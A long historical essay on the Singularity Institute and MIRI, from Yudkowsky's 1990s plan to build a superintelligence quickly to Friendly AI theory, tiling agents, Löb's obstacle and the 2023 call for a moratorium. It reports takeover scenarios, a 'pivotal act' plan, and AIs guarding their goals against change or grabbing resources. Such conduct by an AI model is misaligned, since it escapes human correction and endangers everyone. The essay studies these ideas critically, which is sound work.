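Yudkowsky (2008) wrote *My Naturalistic Awakening* from memory. He admitted there that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and that he couldn't stand reading his old writing. Emails from the time support the outline of his story, though his views in 1999 were more complicated than he remembered.

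### Why any superintelligence would do

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could show that building a superintelligence had to be right. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). If life has a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. If life has no meaning, nothing is right or wrong, and building a superintelligence is no worse than anything else. By this argument, anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity was saying that either wiping out humanity was right or nothing was.

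He explained a more technical version to Nick Bostrom in an email of February 1999. Let p be the probability that some goal really has value. If no goal does, all actions are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference when an AI compares action A with action B. In simpler notation than his, A is better than B by

p × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − p) × 0

where V is the value of each action if something does matter. As long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action comes out ahead. An AI that started with no goals could therefore act as if something mattered, and Yudkowsky expected it to work out what that was as it learned. He told Bostrom that posthuman minds would "find their own goals" whatever goals they started with.

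Bostrom suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value anyway, since this would do no harm if Yudkowsky was right and might save everybody if he was wrong. If there was an objective morality, they could discover it and change their values. Yudkowsky said he could accept this, but he worried that a built-in goal might conflict with the goals the AI worked out for itself and drive it insane. He preferred to explain things to the AI and let it draw its own conclusions. Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the two approaches in *Comparative AI disasters*. He imagined one AI with a built-in goal of maximising joy, which it never had to justify, and another that was the same except that it began with no goal.

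If every superintelligence would turn out well, the only task left was to build one quickly. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". That August he told the Extropians that doing so would take one planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory left connected to the internet. "The whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic," he promised. In December he wrote that AI would end human history before it got ugly, and that nobody really knew what would come next, but it was probably an improvement.

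That "probably" is weaker than the certainty Yudkowsky described in 2008. In March 1999 he had already told the Extropians that his design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and he said readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. This made the design easier to defend philosophically but more alarming to build, because what is most correct to an AI may be terrible for everyone else.

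The zero in the formula was also a mistake, because people don't want an AI to kill them even if the universe contains no objective values.

### A fallback morality

According to Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he realised in 2000 that some people might prefer to stay alive even if life was meaningless. He could have dismissed this on his own premises, since respecting their wishes wouldn't be particularly right in a meaningless universe. But such people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that did respect their wishes, and he hated the idea of anyone fighting over the Singularity.

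Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably prefer not to die. He felt that somebody who helped him out of altruism should never have cause to regret it. So he began to work out how to give an AI a backup morality to use if it found no objective one, thinking he was fixing a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory.

Yudkowsky's email to the Extropians on 14 September 2000 confirms the year, though not his reasons. He wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there was no "meaning of life". This was close to what Bostrom had proposed. Yudkowsky was confident it would work because he had made the same change in his own goals. That is weak evidence, because the AI would not have a human brain.

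Samantha Atkins, a subscriber who was not one of the institute's founders, warned Yudkowsky in the same exchange not to assume that anyone had a reasonably complete grasp of the problem. He agreed that he was still thinking it through. But he said that if he had to write the full instructions for a Sysop immediately, he could do it with some dangerous shortcuts, mostly relying temporarily on trustworthy people. He also said he would have to drop his other work and write a web page about Friendly AI. The page grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, which treats benevolence as something that depends on an AI's design.

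### Waiting for money to start

The institute still meant to build its AI as soon as it could. On 19 April 2001 *Wired* published Declan McCullagh's profile of Yudkowsky, *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). Yudkowsky replied the same day, complaining that it said too much about him and not enough about the theory. In the reply, which McCullagh circulated as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he suggested a sentence that would have intrigued readers: "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

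Yudkowsky was also fed up with people who were angry that the institute had no code. He said the institute openly admitted this and begged for the money to start writing some. In another email that day, he explained that work on Flare, the planned programming language, could not begin until somebody was running it full time, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI.

These emails fit Yudkowsky's later account. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he wrote that by 2001 he had given up the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, but had kept most of the plan he had built on it. He dropped the open-source project but otherwise repeated the usual arguments against banning technology. Because he now had Friendly AI as a "contingency plan", he could admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, that he had been wrong without having to stop and start again.

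His early writing was probably less complacent than he remembered. *Creating Friendly AI* listed most kinds of unfriendly AI among the things that could end the human race, so it does not seem to have treated the danger as remote. In 2008 he explained that he had accepted the danger as an idea but had not felt that it could really happen.

He told McCullagh that he was working on AI because it offered "the greatest available probability of success", not necessarily because he expected to succeed. A year and a half later, by his own account, he decided that having the best available odds was not a good enough reason.

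### Late 2002

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He thought of the two as opposites, because people can plan ahead and evolution can't. He was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. With three examples, he saw that each was what he called an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

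An AI of this sort needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a way of ranking those results. A better model doesn't improve the ranking. The same system will work towards making people happy or making paperclips, depending on which the ranking puts first. Yudkowsky had expected intelligence to give an AI the right goals, but he now saw that it only gave the AI better ways of reaching whatever goals the AI had.

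He later concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nothing would ever use. Presumably this is because an AI that assumes something matters, but never learns what, can always keep collecting things that would be useful for almost any purpose.

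Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this realisation to late 2002 and wrote that he knew at once that he had to stop and say he was not ready and did not know how to build a Friendly AI. He found this hard partly because AI researchers respected people who had code, or at least promised to write some once they had funding.

The date is uncertain. In the comments he said he had finished his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* less than four months before the change. He circulated a draft in April 2002, so the change would have been in the summer unless he was counting from a later version.

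He also stopped less completely than the story suggests. A reader called Dynamically Linked found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered to share his ideas if anyone provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. Since nobody would, and Moore's law was still "ticking", he said the institute would stick to AI. The following April he asked supporters to help find brilliant programmers. He no longer thought he was ready to write an AI, but the institute still intended to build one.

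### A harder goal

In 2001, Yudkowsky had expected Friendliness to be a modest extra job, but the more he worked on it, the less it looked like one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) changed what the AI was supposed to aim at. He wrote that the information was current as of May and should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but he added a note that the insight took two days.

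He no longer wanted programmers to choose what was good for everyone. Instead, they would build an AI that worked out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would act on these wishes as far as they agreed. This was a serious attempt to justify his claim to Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over in deciding whose values an AI should have.

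But it gave the programmers much more to define. They had to specify, precisely enough for a computer, whose wishes counted, which changes to a person's mind were improvements and how much agreement was enough. They also had no right answer to check the result against, because the idea was to get an answer better than their own.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his views, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an English sentence such as "make people happy" could not describe a Friendly AI's values. He thought testing alone could not guarantee that the programmers had passed on the values they intended.

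Hanson did not think any of this removed the conflict. He replied that wanting an AI to follow everyone's considered wishes was still one group's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that somebody who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as somebody who seizes all of it, even though both get what they want. That is a good reply to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't address Hanson's prediction, because people may go to war over a division that somebody else considers fair.

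### Being the best project is not enough

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky concluded from his mistake that you can follow all the rules of science, mean well and run the best project in the world, and your AI can still kill everybody. He wrote that he finally understood that he "was not being graded on a curve". A student who gets 20% in an exam may come top of the class, but a bridge that can bear only 20% of its traffic falls down even if every other bridge is worse.

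Yudkowsky thought fear of rivals made this hard to see. AI researchers can easily imagine a headline announcing that someone else has succeeded, and those who run companies know they can run out of money. He suspected they could not as easily imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. So when somebody raised Friendly AI, they replied that careless projects would overtake anyone who slowed down. He remembered saying such things himself.

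He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and a frightened person can still be right about a race. Whether to wait depends on the numbers. Suppose that a team could launch its AI now with a chance s that it is safe, or do more research and raise the chance to t. While the team is waiting, there is a chance w that a rival launches first and kills everyone. If the team launches its own AI whenever no rival has beaten it, waiting is better when

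(1 − w) × t > s

Here are some invented cases:

| Chance your AI is safe now | Chance after more research | Waiting is better if the chance a rival gets there first is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | below 37.5% |
| 10% | 50% | below 80% |
| 1% | 50% | below 98% |
| 0% | 50% | below 100% |

A team that already has a fairly safe design may have good reason to hurry, but a team whose design is almost certain to be fatal has hardly any, however reckless its competitors are, because it would gain almost nothing by winning. Yudkowsky had decided that he was in the second situation.

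He compared his old position to arguing that you should step on a piece of ground because nobody has shown it contains a landmine. He thought only one rule could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

This breaks the founders' argument at the second half of its fourth premise, the claim that a small group could make its AI benevolent. It leaves the other premises intact. Yudkowsky still expected somebody to build superhuman AI eventually, and he still thought the first one would settle the future. He had not become more favorable to regulation either. He wrote in 2008 that most of what he had said about governments still seemed true, but that many of his hopes for science and private industry now looked just as misguided. If all that is right, it is very important for somebody to learn how to make AI safe, but it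 doesn't follow that anyone should start building before they have learned how.

But if nobody can stop the other projects, one careful group doesn't protect anyone from them by refusing to build.

### Shane Legg's objection

The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised this problem in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's strategy was to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought people working on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved safety before building was unlikely to be the first to build one.

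Yudkowsky replied that "FAI problems are AGI problems", meaning that designing a Friendly AI is one way of designing a general AI, but one that rules out large parts of the space of possible designs as unstable. He argued that nobody could make an AI do the right thing by adding a module later. He also said that you could not see what the problem required until you had completely stopped thinking about your rivals and the time pressure.

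This was a reasonable answer to the idea that safety and design were separate jobs, but it made the timing problem worse. Legg replied that the institute was in that case one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem and allowing itself fewer methods. If so, it was unlikely to build AI first or to affect the future of humanity. Another reader, pdf23ds, concluded, "then we're all doomed."

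Legg's forecast about the institute has held up well. He was also right that people would learn a lot about safety from working with actual AI systems. Yudkowsky's reply did not address that point, but Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, partly conceded it. Nesov said that thinking about AI designs could be useful as long as you did it to understand Friendliness and did not try to build them.

Legg advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because that was probably the one that would matter. He would rather somebody launched a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. Nesov thought this gained very little, because safety was such a small target. He compared it to guessing a 150-bit key when you know the first 100 bits, which leaves about a quadrillion possibilities. Finding ten more bits at the last minute makes you about a thousand times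 more likely to guess the key, but your chance is still only about one in a trillion.

The comparison works if a superintelligence is either exactly right or fatal. If safety comes in degrees, as it does with cars, ten more bits might save many lives. Neither man had evidence about which was true. Legg's advice would help if safety comes in degrees and do little harm if it doesn't, unless a few last-minute precautions encourage someone to launch an AI they otherwise wouldn't have.

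The two were closer on what to do if another project was about to win. Nesov said that persuading its leaders to wait until you had solved Friendliness would turn it into a Friendly AI project. Ben Goertzel, who was leading his own AI project, thought that if a practical team made a breakthrough, people who had thought deeply about the theory would be well placed to guide what it did next. On this view, a group could be useful without building anything, as long as the builders were willing to listen.

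Carl Shulman wrote that it is "not wrong" to argue for fewer precautions because a more reckless competitor might win, but that the argument fails when people use it in a biased way. For example, two equally careful teams may each believe that the other is the dangerous one. Both then cut corners to keep the other from winning, and whichever team wins launches a worse AI than it would have built alone. Yudkowsky's post explains why people might be biased like this, but it doesn't refute the race argument for somebody who has weighed the risks honestly.

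### How much research is enough

A commenter called Yvain argued that Yudkowsky should keep doing research only until the last moment at which he could still win the race to build AI. Yvain reasoned that even an AI Yudkowsky wrote immediately would be more likely to be Friendly than one by a competitor who had never considered Friendliness. He wondered how much research that allowed, and observed that Yudkowsky must have a low opinion of his competitors if he meant to continue until he was completely satisfied.

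Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be 100% certain that an AI would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property when it started, assuming the computer chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of how the AI would modify itself. He thought a lower standard would not force people to think about the problem.

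The theory of self-modification was essential because he expected the AI to rewrite itself perhaps a billion times. Suppose each change has an independent chance e of spoiling the AI's values. The chance that they survive a billion changes is

(1 − e)^1,000,000,000

The chance is almost zero if e is one in a million, and about 37% if e is one in a billion. To reach 90%, e has to be around one in ten billion, and no programmer could establish that by testing the AI for a while. The requirement is much looser if an AI can notice and repair its own errors, but then somebody has to show that it will want to repair them.

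A less patient critic compared the approach to preparing to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it for years. Another reader, Nick Tarleton, replied that it sounded better if you remembered that "writing a bad novel could destroy the world".

Yudkowsky told Yvain that he didn't expect careless competitors to be clever enough to win. He thought that in 2000 he had been about as smart and knowledgeable as anyone could be while still charging ahead towards an unfriendly AI. He believed that anybody much more capable would see the danger and stop, as he had, while everyone else would waste a lot of time on bad methods. He admitted that he was generalising from one case, and called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung.

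He answered Legg's point about timing with a guess about other people. He hoped that understanding the danger and being able to build an AI were correlated strongly enough for the careful people to win. A later commenter, William_Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can have different values, and that some, such as oil company executives, will take risks with other people's lives. He added that even a decent person may work for an institution that pushes them to act on its values instead of their own.

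## From building to research

In May 2004 the Singularity Institute still meant to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn and reason about as wide a range of subjects as a person can. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, called this software project the "centerpiece" of the institute's efforts. He also wrote that the institute's policy was not to start a project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

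Emerson reported that the design for the AI was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness needed much more work. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for him.

When Yudkowsky decided in late 2002 that he was not ready, he kept the plan but made it conditional on a proof that nobody knew how to write.

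The institute had not changed its mind about inevitability either. The same bulletin again listed several independent routes to superhuman intelligence, so closing one would leave the others open. The institute expected AI to arrive before brain-computer interfaces and still wanted to speed up AI's arrival.

### What the tax returns promised

American charities state their purpose in their annual tax returns. The institute rewrote its statement three times, and Timelines quotes all the versions. In shortened form they are:

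| Returns for | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI; support research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI; foster a research community; otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
| 2013 onwards | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence with humane, stable goals |

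In 2007 the institute still promised to build an AI, though it now wanted other people to do research as well. In 2010 it promised a theory. The word "particulars" is vague enough to cover building something, but it is an unlikely word for announcing a software project. By 2013 building an AI came last of four activities and was to be done "as necessary", which most likely means if nobody else was going to build a safe one.

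The 2013 version also says more about inevitability than the others. It assumes "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" will happen but doesn't specify who will do it. In 2001, Yudkowsky had written that the institute's purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

The clause about building appears in the institute's return for 2022, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a web page that compiles the returns. It is still in the return for 2024, which MIRI signed in November 2025, long after it had begun campaigning against superintelligence. But that return also still promises to advise "researchers, leasers and laypeople". "Leasers" is presumably a slip for "leaders", and nobody has corrected it since 2013, so the survival of the clause is poor evidence that anyone was planning to build. The changes of wording are better evidence, because somebody had to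 decide on them.

### Essays to find researchers

Yudkowsky had hoped since 2003 that writing about rationality would attract the programmers he needed. He first wrote the material as a long series of blog posts called the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a community blog, and by April he had finished the series. Most of the Sequences are about probability, errors of judgment and how to change your mind rather than AI.

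He had found it hard to interest people in the institute directly. Supporting it meant taking seriously an event with no precedent, and giving money to that instead of to something more appealing. He decided to go back and explain the basics first, and thought the institute grew faster once he did.

Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011, about nine months after first contacting the institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he pointed to another, more technical reason, which was that nobody can try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out. Researchers in most fields can think carelessly and let experiments correct them, but people working on this problem would have to predict correctly beforehand.

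The argument doesn't rule out learning from weaker AIs. But when a reader asked about experimental research, Muehlhauser replied that at that point it would distract from problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy.

The essays worked as recruitment. According to Timelines, the institute reported in 2009 that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong. Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, also brought in donors. Muehlhauser credited it with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from a 2011 fundraiser. There was less evidence that the institute could teach people to think better. One commenter complained that it kept finding excuses not to publish statistics on its rationality boot camps. In 2012 the institute moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

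### The Summits

The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, though strictly speaking the first one was Stanford University's. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* reports that when a blogger called the institute the main force behind that event, Emerson wrote in to say that a Stanford programme was organising it and the institute was one of three co-sponsors.

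The purpose at first was publicity. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that the institute had kept the price down to $50 so that more people would come and learn about the issue. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people and made a small profit. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) added that it sometimes brought in new researchers, and named the philosopher David Chalmers among the speakers who had gone on to do relevant work. (It also helped the founders of DeepMind to find an early investor.)

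None of this required the institute to build anything. But a conference that excites a thousand people about superhuman AI will make some of them want to build it, and the institute had no way to make sure those people were careful.

### OpenCog

The institute came closest to building a general AI after Ben Goertzel became its director of research in 2007. The next year it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project to create a general AI. Goertzel's company, Novamente, donated software it had developed since 2001. Google's programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer.

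Yudkowsky was urging caution in his posts of September 2008, which is hard to reconcile with his own institute paying for a general AI whose code anybody could take. For about two years the institute backed both Goertzel, who expected people to learn about safety by building, and Yudkowsky, who expected them to need the theory first.

Emerson left early in 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. In its tax returns, the institute began to promise "Artificial General Intelligence" in the year Goertzel arrived and switched to "theory and particulars" in the year he left. This suggests that the 2010 change happened partly because one side had won an internal disagreement. OpenCog continued without the institute and did not produce a superhuman AI.

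### A project for later

By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were describing the institute as too small to do all the necessary work, but able to "get the ball rolling" on research that others could continue. They could not be confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. They also wrote that there would be no point in trying to change the outcome if it were predetermined. By the outcome they meant whether the intelligence explosion would go well, and they still wrote about the explosion itself as something that would happen.

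The institute still planned to build a Friendly AI (FAI). In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff members, who told him that they were still laying "the basic groundwork for a project to build an FAI". They thought that with the right groundwork and the right team, the project might cost several million dollars a year, at a time when the whole institute was spending about $500,000. They described their mission as making sure that somebody built a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one.

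Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable if it came first, but he doubted that the Singularity Institute was the team to build it. He saw few achievements he considered impressive, and suggested that people with rare insights into AI ought to be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation.

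The staff answered that publishing general insights about AI might help someone build the wrong kind. They also said the institute had often changed direction. Flare, for example, might have become impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem.

The institute's initial secrecy followed from its founders' premises. If other people were going to build superhuman AI anyway, sharing research that helped them would bring it closer. But secrecy also made the institute almost impossible to judge, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it was withholding dangerous results or had none.

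Six months later the institute adopted its first strategic plan, which had three strategies: solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, find people and money, and run the organisation better. Staff would visit the Math Olympiad to look for researchers, keep work logs and write a whistleblower policy. Another $500,000 a year would pay for two more researchers, a summer school and prizes for solving important problems. The plan did not mention building an AI, even with the extra money.

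In the covering letter, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, wrote about what would happen "when", rather than "if", machines became better than people at designing AI. The institute's plan no longer included building the AI, but Yudkowsky, its main researcher, still hoped to finish his books, study mathematics for at least a year, work out the theory and then write and run it.

Muehlhauser was more flexible. That December he said the institute was not relying on Friendly AI alone, and that if other organisations did its work better, it would make sense to close it and give them its staff and money. The founders could not easily have said this in 2000, when they saw no other organisation attempting the job.

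### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 GiveWell announced that it did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He also questioned whether its staff and structure were suited to the task.

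One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it shows you a route and you decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and take over the car. Karnofsky thought a very powerful AI could also be a tool, which would make many of the institute's worries unnecessary. Nobody would have to give it a complete and permanent account of human values, because people would look at its suggestions and choose which to follow.

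The distinction between tools and agents is real, and most of the useful AI of the next ten years did arrive as tools. But it is less reassuring when the AI is far more intelligent than its users. You can check a route on a map, but you might not be able to check a plan for a new medicine or an economic policy. If you follow such a plan without understanding it, the tool is more or less making the decision. Tools also turned into agents quite easily. Companies found that a model that could answer questions about software could also write and run it, and customers preferred that.

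Karnofsky also rejected some supporters' argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving seven billion people is worth seven lives on average. But anyone can invent a cause with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and the argument would support all of them. The institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they did not rely on it either.

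Muehlhauser read the critique before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. Karnofsky counted this concession in the institute's favour. The complaints about competence had some basis, since people working for the institute had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published full replies to the critique later in the year it appeared.

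Karnofsky mainly criticized the founders' fourth premise. He could accept that superhuman AI was dangerous and still doubt that this small group was the right one to deal with it.

### A mathematics institute

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation in Silicon Valley, announced that it had acquired the Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute took its present name, MIRI. In April it held a party for about fifty people in San Francisco to celebrate becoming a mathematics research institute, which Muehlhauser (2013) called its "relaunch" in *Greetings from The Executive Director*. Yudkowsky and eleven visiting researchers were partway through a workshop at the time.

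Two days after the party, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI's spending fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to $0.70 million in 2013, according to Siviq, probably because it no longer had a conference to pay for.

Emerson had announced in 2004 that the institute could not start building without a proof, so it made sense to hire people who were good at proofs. The new strategy also let MIRI be useful without being first to build AI, since another group could use its theorems, though the plan now depended on that group being willing to use them.

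### Can an AI trust its successor?

MIRI's staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that one of their main questions was how to build a system that can keep changing its own source code while its overall goal stays the same. There is an informal reason to think this should be easy. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that most AIs would protect their goals in the same way, as long as they could correctly predict the effects of changing themselves.

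Making the prediction turned out to be the difficult part. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents."

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The AI is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same safety rule and also uses T.

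1. The AI can read the successor's program, so it knows that the successor will do only what it has proved to be safe in T.
2. The AI cannot predict which actions those will be, since the point of a better successor is that it will think of new ones.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that covers every possible action b: if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The guarantee looks harmless, because the AI relies on T every time it acts. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a surprising theorem about systems like T. For any statement P,

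if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Let P be "b is safe". If the AI could prove the guarantee for every b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including releasing a plague. So if T doesn't prove that harmful actions are safe, the AI cannot prove the guarantee, and its own rule forbids it from building the successor.

For example, let P be "1 = 2". Since 1 does not equal 2, the guarantee for P means that T never proves 1 = 2, and so does not contradict itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to other statements.

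One workaround is to give the first AI a stronger system than its successor. Call the original system T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ make the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. That successor can't approve one of its own, because there is no weaker system for the next AI to use. Starting with Tₙ allows n generations. Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested that an AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code, and a programmer could allow for that by starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. But each AI would still have to use a weaker system than its predecessor, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve.

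MIRI's researchers looked for a better approach. In one that came out of the first workshops, the AI uses probabilities instead of certainties. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign nearly accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. They proved that such an assignment exists but did not give a method for calculating it.

In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues went further in *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm also learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable, in a precise sense. A computer could run it in principle, but it is far too slow for practical use.

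This was real progress on a hard question, and an outside expert in machine learning thought highly of it, but it probably didn't bring safe AI any closer. Today's AIs are neural networks trained on data. They don't have a list of axioms or prove that their actions are safe, so Löb's obstacle doesn't arise for them in this form. MIRI could reply that if nobody knows what would justify an ideal reasoner in trusting its successor, nobody knows what would justify a messy one either. That is a good reason to study the problem, but engineers still wouldn't know what to do.

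Funders had mixed feelings too. Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the institute, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. The following year, Open Philanthropy's programme officer Daniel Dewey set out the case for MIRI's work but thought other approaches were more promising, such as having AIs learn from people how to reason. After the good review of *Logical Induction*, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to the figures in Timelines, grants to MIRI through Open Philanthropy totalled about $14 million from 2016 to early 2020.

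### New directions and slow progress

In July 2016 MIRI also announced a research agenda on machine learning, the kind of AI that companies were building. The agenda was about making advanced AI safe and did not include a project to build it. MIRI probably chose machine learning because it thought other people might use it to build very powerful AI. A year later, MIRI said it would do relatively little of this work in the coming year because two of the researchers had left and a third was on leave.

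In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that no event would make everyone realize general AI was close and make it respectable to worry, so people should not wait for one. He discussed when general AI would arrive and how little warning there would be, and treated its arrival as something to prepare for.

MIRI had meanwhile started new lines of research but told the public very little about them. In a November 2018 update, its executive director, Nate Soares, and other staff explained that they were seeking "deconfusion", which means learning to think clearly about subjects that still confuse even experts. They also announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default. MIRI had just hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, who said the policy would not apply to his own work.

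The update does not seem to have included a plan to build a superhuman AI. Siviq records that the clause about doing so "as necessary" stayed in that year's tax return, along with the misprints. But the secrecy shows that the staff still acted on the inevitability premise. Keeping ideas about AI private makes most sense if you expect someone else to use them to build a dangerous AI. The staff had given Karnofsky the same reason in 2011.

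MIRI's secrecy about its research may have reduced its donations. Its year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, about $950,000 in 2018 and about $600,000 in 2019. When the staff looked into the decline, they listed several possible causes, including the difficulty of evaluating unpublished research, lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in tax law. The 2017 total had also included an unusually large gift of cryptocurrency, so secrecy was probably not the main reason for the decline.

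On 21 December 2020 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that progress on the private research it had begun in 2017 had been slow and that MIRI felt the need to change course. Some of its public work had gone better. Garrabrant, for example, had just published a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents. But the leadership had put most of its hopes in the private programme, and outsiders could learn little from its failure because MIRI had not published what it tried.

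The update concerned MIRI's own research, and slow progress there gave no reason to think that AI companies would slow down too. MIRI did not announce that it had given up on building Friendly AI, but it had not found a theory that would let it begin. Money was no longer the obstacle, since MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, more than enough to cover the "several million dollars per year" that its staff had once expected such a project to cost.

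## From research to a campaign against building

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan to replace its failed research programme. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. Bourgon (2024), by then MIRI's chief executive, quoted him in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Readers could take the announcement as an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was real. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its opening, where Yudkowsky said it was obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". Alignment is the current name for what the founders called Friendliness.

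That June, in a post called "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky explained why he thought restraint would not prevent disaster either. He argued that people could not simply decide not to build general AI, because the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train it were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful countries and companies held back, weaker ones would build it later. The only exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress, which he mentioned in passing and did not propose.

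He still had some hope for what he called a pivotal act, in which a careful group builds an AI just powerful enough to stop everyone else from building one. This was the founders' plan in outline, but he now had much less confidence in it. Nine months later he asked governments to impose the halt instead.

### The TIME article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME a week later, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

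Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of GPUs, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

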